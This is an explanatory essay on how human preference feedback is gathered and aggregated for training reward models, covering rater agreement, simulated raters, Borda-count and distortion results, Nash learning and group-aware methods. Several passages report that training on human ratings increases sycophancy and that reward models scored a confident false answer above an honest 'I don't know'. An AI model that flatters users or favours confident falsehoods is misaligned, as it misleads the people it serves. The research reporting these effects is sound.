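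A language model that helps write the key may favour reward models that resemble it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) criticises the original RewardBench for this, because GPT-4 chose some of its correct responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) is somewhat reassuring. Three doctoral students labelled each of 50 items that the paper's ten best reward models often got wrong, and the students' majority agreed with the key on 98% of them. This was a demanding test, because mistakes in a key should be most common among the items that good models fail. But 50 items are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

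*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) faces the same problem with long research reports. Language models score the reports, and the highest-scoring one counts as the correct choice. The paper responds that only one of the 19 models tested had any part in the labelling, and that people verified every label. This mostly rules out models grading themselves, but models from different companies may still favour similar reports. The benchmark also excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, to keep the test difficult. A small scoring error could reverse the order of the remaining pairs, so the human check matters a great deal. Three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports separately and discussed any differences until they agreed, which produces a single ranking even when experts have good reasons to disagree.

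### Human judgement as a simulation

Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the raters with a reward function the researchers choose. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on the labels. Because they could compute the gold score of any response, they could measure how far a policy trained on an imperfect copy strayed from the gold reward.

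Gao and colleagues' gold model always chose the response with the higher score, so labels for the same pair could never split 70/30, however small the gap between the scores. Because the labels didn't reflect the size of the gap, the learned rewards had to be rescaled afterwards using probabilities from the gold model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also starts from error-free preferences, and it sets the scale so that the average preference has a probability of 0.9. In simulations, the researcher often chooses how reliable the raters are.

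*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, simulates raters who make random errors. The simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scores two responses, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability of choosing each response, and draws a choice at random according to those probabilities. The learner fits its own reward model with the same formula. It keeps 100 slightly different reward estimates and selects the pair of responses on which they disagree most, because a choice between those two should teach it the most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method did as well as a standard method with 200,000. The paper projects a thousandfold advantage at a million choices by extending curves fitted to the results.

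The same simulator also judged the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that the learner can learn the simulator's preferences from far fewer labels. It can't show whether people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, because the simulated raters are built to do so. None of them gets tired or belongs to a group with opposing values. If real people answer erratically on the pairs that are most informative to the learner, the advantage could be smaller.

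Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the learner, so its preferences are more complex than the learner's. A larger simulator helps test whether the learner can fit a complicated reward function, but it doesn't test the rule that links rewards to choices, and it can't reveal mistakes the simulator picked up from its human training data. If the simulator scores A 0.85 higher than B because of an appealing falsehood in A, a policy that always produces A will win 70% of comparisons against one that always produces B, which will count as progress in the experiment.

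Simulations in which raters follow the assumed model exactly are still useful for finding methods that fail even under ideal conditions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses them sensibly. It states that its 50 simulated participants follow the model its inference assumes, and it reports the simulation results alongside experiments with people.

Researchers can also have a language model role-play a particular person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o then role-played each participant from their profile. The simulated rankings gave almost the same average strengths for the four chatbots as the human rankings, with a correlation of at least 0.98, but they were poor at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite 40% of the time after reading the real conversations and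 32% of the time after holding its own. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A newer model might do better, but these results show that matching the averages is weak evidence that a model can predict individual raters' preferences.

### What each role requires

Developers need a reason to defer to human judgement, however they use it. Each of Coyne's three roles for raters, introduced earlier, gives a different reason and requires a different way of collecting data. The evidence role has two rows in the table below because a rater can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks.

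| Role | What counts as an error | Whom to recruit | Does agreement validate the data? | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Departing from what the designers would say | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | Getting the fact wrong | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters is a good sign | Usually one verdict |
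| Evidence about community views | Misreporting those views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | No, since communities disagree | The share of people holding each view |
| Authority | Misreading the question or answering unreasonably | A random, representative sample | No, since members may legitimately disagree | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

In the running example, suppose the designers prefer B. If the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the seventy who chose A made mistakes. If the aim is to learn what the community thinks, the finding is that 70% prefer A, and nobody made a mistake. If the raters have authority and the rule is majority vote, A wins, but the thirty who chose B weren't wrong.

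Coyne thinks the raters' right role depends on the question. Designers may reasonably set a chatbot's tone themselves, but they should ask knowledgeable people about a medicine's dosage and ask the community whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne recommends giving a representative panel authority on politically controversial topics. Developers would then collect data separately for each kind of question. Coyne admits this leaves open how to weigh the results against one another.

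The wording of a question can also indicate which role raters should take. "Which best fits company policy?" asks them to judge as the designers would, while "Would most people find this offensive?" asks them for evidence about the community. If the instructions only ask whether a response is harmful, some raters may guess what the company wants while others give their own opinion. Pooling their answers then combines replies to different questions.

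### What developers have done

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers screened prospective raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on both flagging sensitive text and comparing responses.

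The quotation gives only part of their view, though. They also say they are aligning the model to the preferences of the raters and of the customers who wrote the prompts, and they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The changes to the raters' instructions are better evidence of extension. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same response could therefore be the right choice in training and the wrong one in evaluation, even if no rater's values had changed.

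*BeaverTails* (2023) describes how researchers building a safety dataset enforced their own standard by accepting a batch of labels only if an inspection found at least 90% agreement. Early on, the researchers and the 70 crowdworkers disagreed about how to treat topics such as gun control. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The rise shows that the crowdworkers learned to apply the researchers' standard, not necessarily that they became better at recognising harm.

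Anthropic took the opposite approach to screening. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality and variety of their written conversations, and didn't filter them by agreement. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result if the crowdworkers' job was to extend the researchers' judgement. But if the crowdworkers were providing evidence about what is helpful, as Coyne believes, the researchers may have been wrong in some of the cases where they disagreed.

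Coyne adds that Anthropic weakened the crowdworkers' independence by discussing hard cases with them in a Slack channel, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. OpenAI's researchers did say that they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

For authority, Coyne points to the system in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which classifies online comments as toxic or not. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four racial groups. The software selects matching raters from an existing dataset, predicts how each would judge the comment, and combines the predictions. When 18 moderators chose juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and 14% of the classifications changed.

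Jury learning makes explicit whose views count, but most of the authority seems to remain with the moderator. The moderator chooses the jury, and its members never see the comment being judged. The software can also show the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict, so a moderator could decide on a verdict first and then pick a jury that would give it.

### Roles that conflict

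Coyne argues that authority and extension can't be combined. A panel has authority because it represents the public, and removing the people who disagree with the designers makes it unrepresentative. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because a rater can't follow both the designers' idea of harm and an independent standard when the two differ. They are compatible when the designers aim to follow that standard. For example, if the designers want the system to reflect the community's views, a rater who reports those views accurately follows both.

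A verdict can more easily be both evidence and authority. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts select jurors at random.

An incoherent mixture can also mislead the public. A company could remove the panel members it disagreed with and still say that a representative panel made the decision. If the system then caused harm, the panel might get some of the blame even though the company had kept most of the control.

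One objection is that raters can never have real authority, because the designers write the questions, pay the raters and decide what to do with the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate power, as governments do when they create independent agencies to supervise them. This works in principle, but laws often protect such agencies, whereas a developer who dislikes a verdict can quietly reword the question and hire new raters. A panel of raters would have firmer authority if the developer promised in advance to follow its decision and others could check that it did. The objection suggests that few existing projects have given raters real authority, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

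### When a language model replaces the rater

Many developers now have a language model compare the responses instead of human raters. In constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, and a language model judges how well responses follow them. Coyne concludes that the standard comes partly from the designers, who choose the principles, and partly from the model's training text. That text, written by people who were never asked to compare these responses, shapes how the model interprets words such as "harmful".

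More specific principles leave less to the model's interpretation. Human raters can also work from something close to a constitution. Coyne claims that the principles in ordinary RLHF are typically too thin to contain the designers' preferences, but InstructGPT's instructions for evaluating responses were quite detailed. For example, raters were supposed to prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the topic was high-stakes, such as medical advice.

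The standard also depends on who writes the principles. In collective constitutional AI, a body chosen to represent the public writes them, so the model extends that body's judgement rather than the designers'. In inverse constitutional AI, a language model infers the principles from existing human comparisons, so the original raters' verdicts become the standard again.

Repeated answers from one model shouldn't count as votes from different people. If a model prefers A in 70 of 100 runs, the other 30 runs don't represent thirty people who value B. More runs would give a better estimate of how often the model chooses A but wouldn't correct any bias in its judgement. A model can also share human biases and add its own. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users favoured longer and more flattering responses about as much as people did, but they were far more influenced by where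 a chatbot appeared on the screen.

### Mistakes that raters share

If the raters' verdict defines which response is correct, the raters can't all be wrong. Yet Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, despite instructions to reward honesty. The researchers could recognise this as a mistake only because they had a standard other than the raters' verdict, namely whether the links worked.

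Their preference models (another name for reward models) could also favor false answers. In the worst case, the models scored a confident explanation of US presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know", even though the explanation said there were 270 electors when there are 538. Researchers had written both responses by hand, so the responses may have been unlike anything in the training data. But we should expect this kind of failure from a system that learns what sounds good to people who don't check the facts.

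Kirk and colleagues found that people reward flattery as well. When they held response length and other traits constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a 10-point scale went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. People rewarded a useful trait, concrete specificity, about twice as strongly. Training on human preferences increased both traits. If the ratings define quality, both changes are improvements, and the developer has no grounds for keeping one and removing the other.

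The same assumption gives a rater who believes a claim without checking it as much weight as one who checks. Suppose the thirty raters who chose B had looked up a claim in A and found it false, while the seventy who chose A had believed it without checking. A benchmark based on the majority's choice would mark a reward model correct for preferring A. A simulator trained on the same answers would give the same result, because the goal, the benchmark and the simulator would all depend on the same seventy people's choices.

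## What does disagreement between raters mean?

The more often raters disagree, the more a system's behavior depends on whose choices it follows. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Agreement in several recent datasets is about that low.

### How often raters agree

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.070, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a choice between two options, that means two raters agreed about 54% of the time.

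Raters agreed more often on other tasks, but agreement was rarely high. Five raters compared drama scripts for *DramaGrow* (2026), and all five gave the same answer on 54 of 96 pairs. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing, but any two of them agreed only about 57% of the time. Pairwise agreement was 56% when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). Even the experts in *GDPval* (2025), who spent over an hour on average comparing work from their own occupation, agreed only 71% of the time. Agreement approached 80% in *TaP* (2025), but its three raters were all Chinese-speaking PhD students interested in computer science.

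Published figures can leave out disagreement that raters expressed. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of helpfulness ratings, collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. Together with other quality checks, this raised the weighted Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, from 0.465 to 0.706. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has a κ of 0.890. A high κ shows that the labels are consistent, but it overstates how much people agree if dissenting labels have been removed.

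Raters also can't disagree about responses they never see. If someone asks for comfort after a death and every candidate response is secular, a religious rater can't choose a spiritual one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses written to reflect different values. Their preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four sampled responses contained one with traditional values 15% of the time. Asking a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

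Some disagreement between raters occurs because individual raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of them.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2, counting its discarded ratings. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by apparent cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

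| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
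| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements, which contradicts the view that the minority label is usually a mistake. In one example, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database), and the two responses reflected different but sensible readings of the request. One described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt, as a real server would.

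This evidence is good but indirect. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and when three of them sorted the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6). We also can't tell from a difference in length whether a rater wanted the longer response or was too tired to notice that it was padded.

In the short-story study, each pair contained a story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Overall, the seven raters chose the reasoning model's story 55% of the time. If they had differed only by chance, nearly all of them would have chosen it between 42% and 68% of the time. One chose it 80% of the time and another 37%, so at least some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. A panel of language-model judges favoured the reasoning model in 98% of pairs, so a developer who used those judges instead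 of people would have seen almost no disagreement.

Forcing people to choose one response can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three raters per prompt, from a group of 20 Malaysians, marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. Someone asked about Malaysia's independence, for example, might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response. But raters accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they share particular cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that.

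### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what a reward model learns from people who disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model. If u(a, z) is the value of response a in hidden context z, the share of answers that favour a over b is

p(a, b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z),

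with ties counting as half.

In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model has no data on which customers are wealthy, so it gives lower scores to responses that include this information. The chatbot then learns to leave it out, which benefits most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

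Hidden context can also be the instructions a rater followed or the day of the week. It can even be random error, which makes Thurstone's account of misperception a special case. This breadth is useful for proving theorems, but it keeps the framework from separating values from mistakes. The cause is part of z whether a rater prefers B, clicked on B by accident or believed a false claim in A.

### The Borda count

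Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count when it is fit to unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common. A response's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the other responses.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, a small change to any one reward can't improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative for response a to zero gives

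Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other response c. The predicted win rates for a therefore add up to the same total as the real ones, even if the individual predictions are wrong. The total on the right is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of other responses.

Adding one half to each side includes a prediction for a against itself in the sum on the left, since σ(0) = ½. That sum then covers the same responses for every a, so it depends on a only through r(a), and it increases with r(a). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Developers sometimes add a small penalty on large rewards, but its contribution also increases with r(a), so the order stays the same.

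The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The last column of the table shows the Bradley–Terry rewards that fit best, with A's set to zero.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
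| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that only 42% would choose A over B. If the developer removes C, which is nobody's first choice, A gets the highest reward instead. This also happens with C included if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C.

B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. But a developer who fits a reward model usually hasn't decided to prefer compromises to majority favourites. The outcome depends on which responses the language model happened to generate and how often raters saw each pair. Because training works as a Borda election, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

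### How much people care

The Borda count depends only on where each person ranks a response, so it ignores how strongly they prefer one response to another. Suppose the seventy raters who chose A each gain 1 from getting A instead of B, while the thirty who chose B each lose 4. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so raters would be better off on average with B. A still gets the higher reward because it wins 70 to 30.

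If the thirty had lost only 1 each, the average change would have been +0.4. The records are identical in both cases if raters answer without error. Because no method can tell the cases apart, none can always recover average utility from comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Ordinary regression would recover the average if people could report their utilities directly and on a common scale.

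Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and come from the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds, then a single reward does rank responses by average utility. Many small differences in taste may roughly meet these conditions. The Pell Grant case doesn't, because the large deviations all come from one group of students and concern one kind of response.

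Ignoring intensity also has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### The cost in the worst case

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes Boltzmann-rational choices, with the same β for everyone. How often people choose the response they like less therefore gives some information about how strongly they prefer the other. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method delivers half the best achievable average utility.

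When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

To see where the loss comes from, let β = 5 and suppose that 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The first group chooses the special response 99.3% of the time and the second chooses it 48.8% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. Every other response also wins half, so the data don't distinguish the special one from the rest. But its average utility is about 0.025, while that of the others is just under 0.01. With many responses, a method would pick the best one only by luck, and would usually pick one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

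The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so raising one person's gap from 0.01 to 1 multiplies that person's stake by 100 but their effect on the win rate by only about 40. A method that linked several comparisons from each person might do better. The bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others, including standard training and Nash learning.

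Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, standard training selects the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training is then at most the square of the unavoidable distortion, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, it is at least roughly β, which is twice the unavoidable distortion. DPO has the same distortion as standard training in their analysis.

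### Why the penalty makes it worse

The penalty can rule out a response even though most of the comparisons involved it. Take three responses, X, Y and Z, again with β = 5. Suppose 97% of people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while 3% value Y at 1 and the other two at 0. Then 71% would choose X over Y. But against Z, Y wins 3.6% of the time and X only 3.2%, because the 3% who value Y almost always choose it.

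If raters compare X and Y with Z several hundred times as often as they compare X with Y, the fitted reward for Y ends up higher than X's. This is harmless as long as the policy can produce Z, which most people want. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z, and the penalty stops the trained policy from moving far enough to produce it, the trained policy produces Y instead. X has an average utility of 0.19, more than six times Y's 0.03. At β = 10, with a much smaller minority, the same construction gives a ratio of about 600. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair jointly instead of sampling them independently.

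The exponential result requires a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. Developers often collect data that way, so the typical loss could be much smaller. The mismatch is more likely when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

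### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies that answer the same prompt, instead of giving each response a reward. A policy's payoff is the share of raters who prefer its response minus the share who prefer its opponent's. The aim is to find an equilibrium policy, which no opponent can beat on average.

In the example with rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, the Nash policy always gives A, which wins 60% of the time against either alternative. It still always gives A if C is removed. Sometimes every response loses to another. If three equal groups have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can represent this cycle. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time.

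If there is a limit on how far policies can move from the reference policy, it applies to both players. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any opponent within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that, at β = 5, a policy that does this well must have at least 1/2.5 of that opponent's average utility. Nash learning therefore achieves the unavoidable bound for any reference policy and any way of choosing the pairs. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would pick X because most people prefer X to Y, although it would need enough of the rare direct comparisons between them to learn this.

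Even the best possible guarantee can be weak, because the bound rises without limit as β grows. If raters make no errors, Nash learning does not correct for unequal stakes. When seventy people each gain 1 from A and thirty each lose 4, it chooses A, as standard training does.

### Different responses for different groups

All these methods use the same policy for every user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a system that is given each user's group memberships. Suppose half the users value only A and half value only B. Any policy that treats them alike satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that responds according to each user's group can satisfy everyone.

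Because one person may be a doctor, a parent and over sixty, training separately for each group would mean training on every combination of groups, with very little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one response distribution per group and give each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. Each new comparison updates the distributions and weights of all the rater's groups. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the population, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

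They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the ratings served as the true utilities. The method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Training one policy for everybody had raised average utility but left several groups worse off than no training.

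In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The new method scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36. These tests are small and exploratory, with a handful of fixed options. The researchers also chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the method may gain less with groups that predict preferences poorly.

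### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean m and a spread s for each response, and

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility levels. Developers can train either version on ordinary comparisons without knowing anything about the raters.

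The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The reward model's input didn't include which of the two qualities a rater had judged. They gave the trained models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. A standard model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so 4% of the time, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. One trained on both did so 25% of the time.

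Predicting a range did not help by itself. The version with fixed utility levels rated the harmful response higher 32% of the time when the researchers compared average utilities, but only 13% of the time when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. Scoring by the bottom 1% penalizes responses that are helpful but harmful because their ranges are wide. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

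The result is promising, but the test covered only the scoring of prepared responses, not a chatbot trained on the scores. The method suits cases where the low end of the range represents danger, but on a question of taste, the same caution would favour bland responses that nobody dislikes. Both careless answers and conflicting values can widen the range, so its width alone doesn't identify the cause.

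Detecting disagreement is useful in itself, but ordinary reward models are poor at it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 between two responses when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred each response. Their distributional models distinguished these cases better, scoring 0.16 higher than standard models on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1. More recent work uses several raters' answers to each pair directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of raters who chose each response, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated judges to predict the whole distribution of human verdicts.

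### Personal rewards and the worst-off group

A more direct remedy is to learn a separate reward function for each person, so that rater j chooses A over B with probability σ(rⱼ(A) − rⱼ(B)). Unlike a personal β, separate reward functions can represent two careful people who want opposite things. Learning them requires knowing which answers came from the same person, and having either many answers from that person or a way to use answers from similar people. Public datasets often don't meet these requirements. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset doesn't identify its raters, and the median participant in PRISM, a dataset designed to capture diverse views, gave 19 comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset to fill this gap, and its median is 67 comparisons per person.

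Their experiments also show that knowing exactly who each rater is isn't enough to learn the raters' values if the candidate responses are too similar. They had GPT-4o label the PRISM prompts as someone with particular values would, then trained models on the labels. With the original responses from 21 models, the trained models were barely better than the starting model at expressing those values. With deliberately diverse responses written by one model, the trained models won about 70–90% of comparisons with the starting model. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiments test whether a method can learn a given set of values. Real people's values may be harder to learn.

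A risk of personal rewards is that if someone chose A because they believed a false claim in it, a system that learns their reward will give them more responses like A.

Another approach is to choose the single policy that gives the worst-off group the highest expected reward. This requires group membership data during training, but not when people use the system. It also requires comparing reward levels between groups, and raters' choices don't determine those levels. In the running example, let the seventy and the thirty be two groups. Relative to B, the first group gains 1 from A and the second loses 4. If B is worth 0 to both groups, any use of A leaves the second group below zero, so the best policy never gives A. Now set each group's less preferred response to 0 instead, which doesn't change the answers predicted from raters. A is then worth 1 to the first group and B is worth 4 to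 the second, so the best policy gives A 80% of the time and both groups get an expected reward of 0.8.

Brodkey and colleagues note that some methods avoid this by minimising the largest training loss of any group. This ensures that the policy fits every group's answers reasonably well, but not that every group is well off.

| Method | What it needs to know about raters | What users get |
|---|---|---|
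| One shared reward | Nothing | One policy, based on the Borda count |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing, though several raters per pair help | One policy, which can avoid divisive responses |
| Nash learning | Nothing | One policy that no other beats on average |
| Groupwise learning | Group membership, in training and in use | A mixture suited to the user's groups |
| Personal rewards | Which answers came from whom, and who the user is | A policy for each person |
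| Worst-off group | Group membership in training, and comparable reward levels | One policy that protects the group with least |

### The case for a single reward

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to keep using a single reward. On factual questions, raters' preferences shouldn't change the answer, and pooling their judgements can cancel out independent mistakes. A single reward also requires no personal information and can be trained on every comparison. A personal reward based on 19 comparisons may mostly capture noise, especially if people reverse themselves as often as they did in the repeated comparisons.

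Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. For example, a developer can't sensibly let each user's preferences decide whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. Who should make these decisions is a separate question.

A single policy can still accommodate different preferences by asking what the user wants. If a request has two sensible readings, a short question may serve both groups of raters better than A or B would. Developers would need evaluations that allow for such questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, and that they can penalise a system for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

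## What if there is no settled preference behind the answer?

Asking chatbot users what they want helps only if they know. Nearly every feedback model assumes that they do. The flip-rate and Boltzmann models add errors to a preference that already exists. The methods for handling disagreement let preferences differ between people but still assume that each person has one before being asked. Since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have found that this assumption is often false.

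### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when guessing would have produced 50%. If opinions had drifted gradually, answers four years apart should have matched less often than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally often. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest had none and answered more or less at random. If the people without opinions are equally likely to pick either side, a 65% match implies that only 30% have a firm opinion, because those 30% always match and half of the other 70% match by chance.

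Some later researchers preferred a less drastic explanation. Suppose everyone has a firm opinion but reports the wrong side 23% of the time, perhaps because the question is vague. Two answers from the same person would again match about 65% of the time, however far apart the interviews were. If the two sides are equally popular, even a third interview can't tell the two explanations apart, because both predict that just under half of people take the same side all three times. The difference matters to a learner because asking each person many more times would uncover the opinions of people who misreport them, but nothing about people who are guessing.

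In the running example, 40 raters might prefer A while the other 60 have no preference and guess, splitting evenly between A and B. The result is 70 to 30, although nobody prefers B. If the same hundred people answered again, about 70% would repeat their answers, compared with the 58% expected if each person chose A at random with 70% probability every time. A form with a "don't know" option might have revealed the guessing the first time.

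### Preferences that depend on the question

People can also form a preference while they are answering, and the way the question is asked can affect which preference they form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average.

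About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare. The students had also rated the strength of each preference, and the ratings were as high for the preferences they reversed as for the others, so indifference can't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, but have no such starting point when they choose between bets.

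Real money and careful instructions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Fourteen students played for cash and answered each question three times. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A researcher who collected only the choices or only the prices would have thought this student's preferences were settled.

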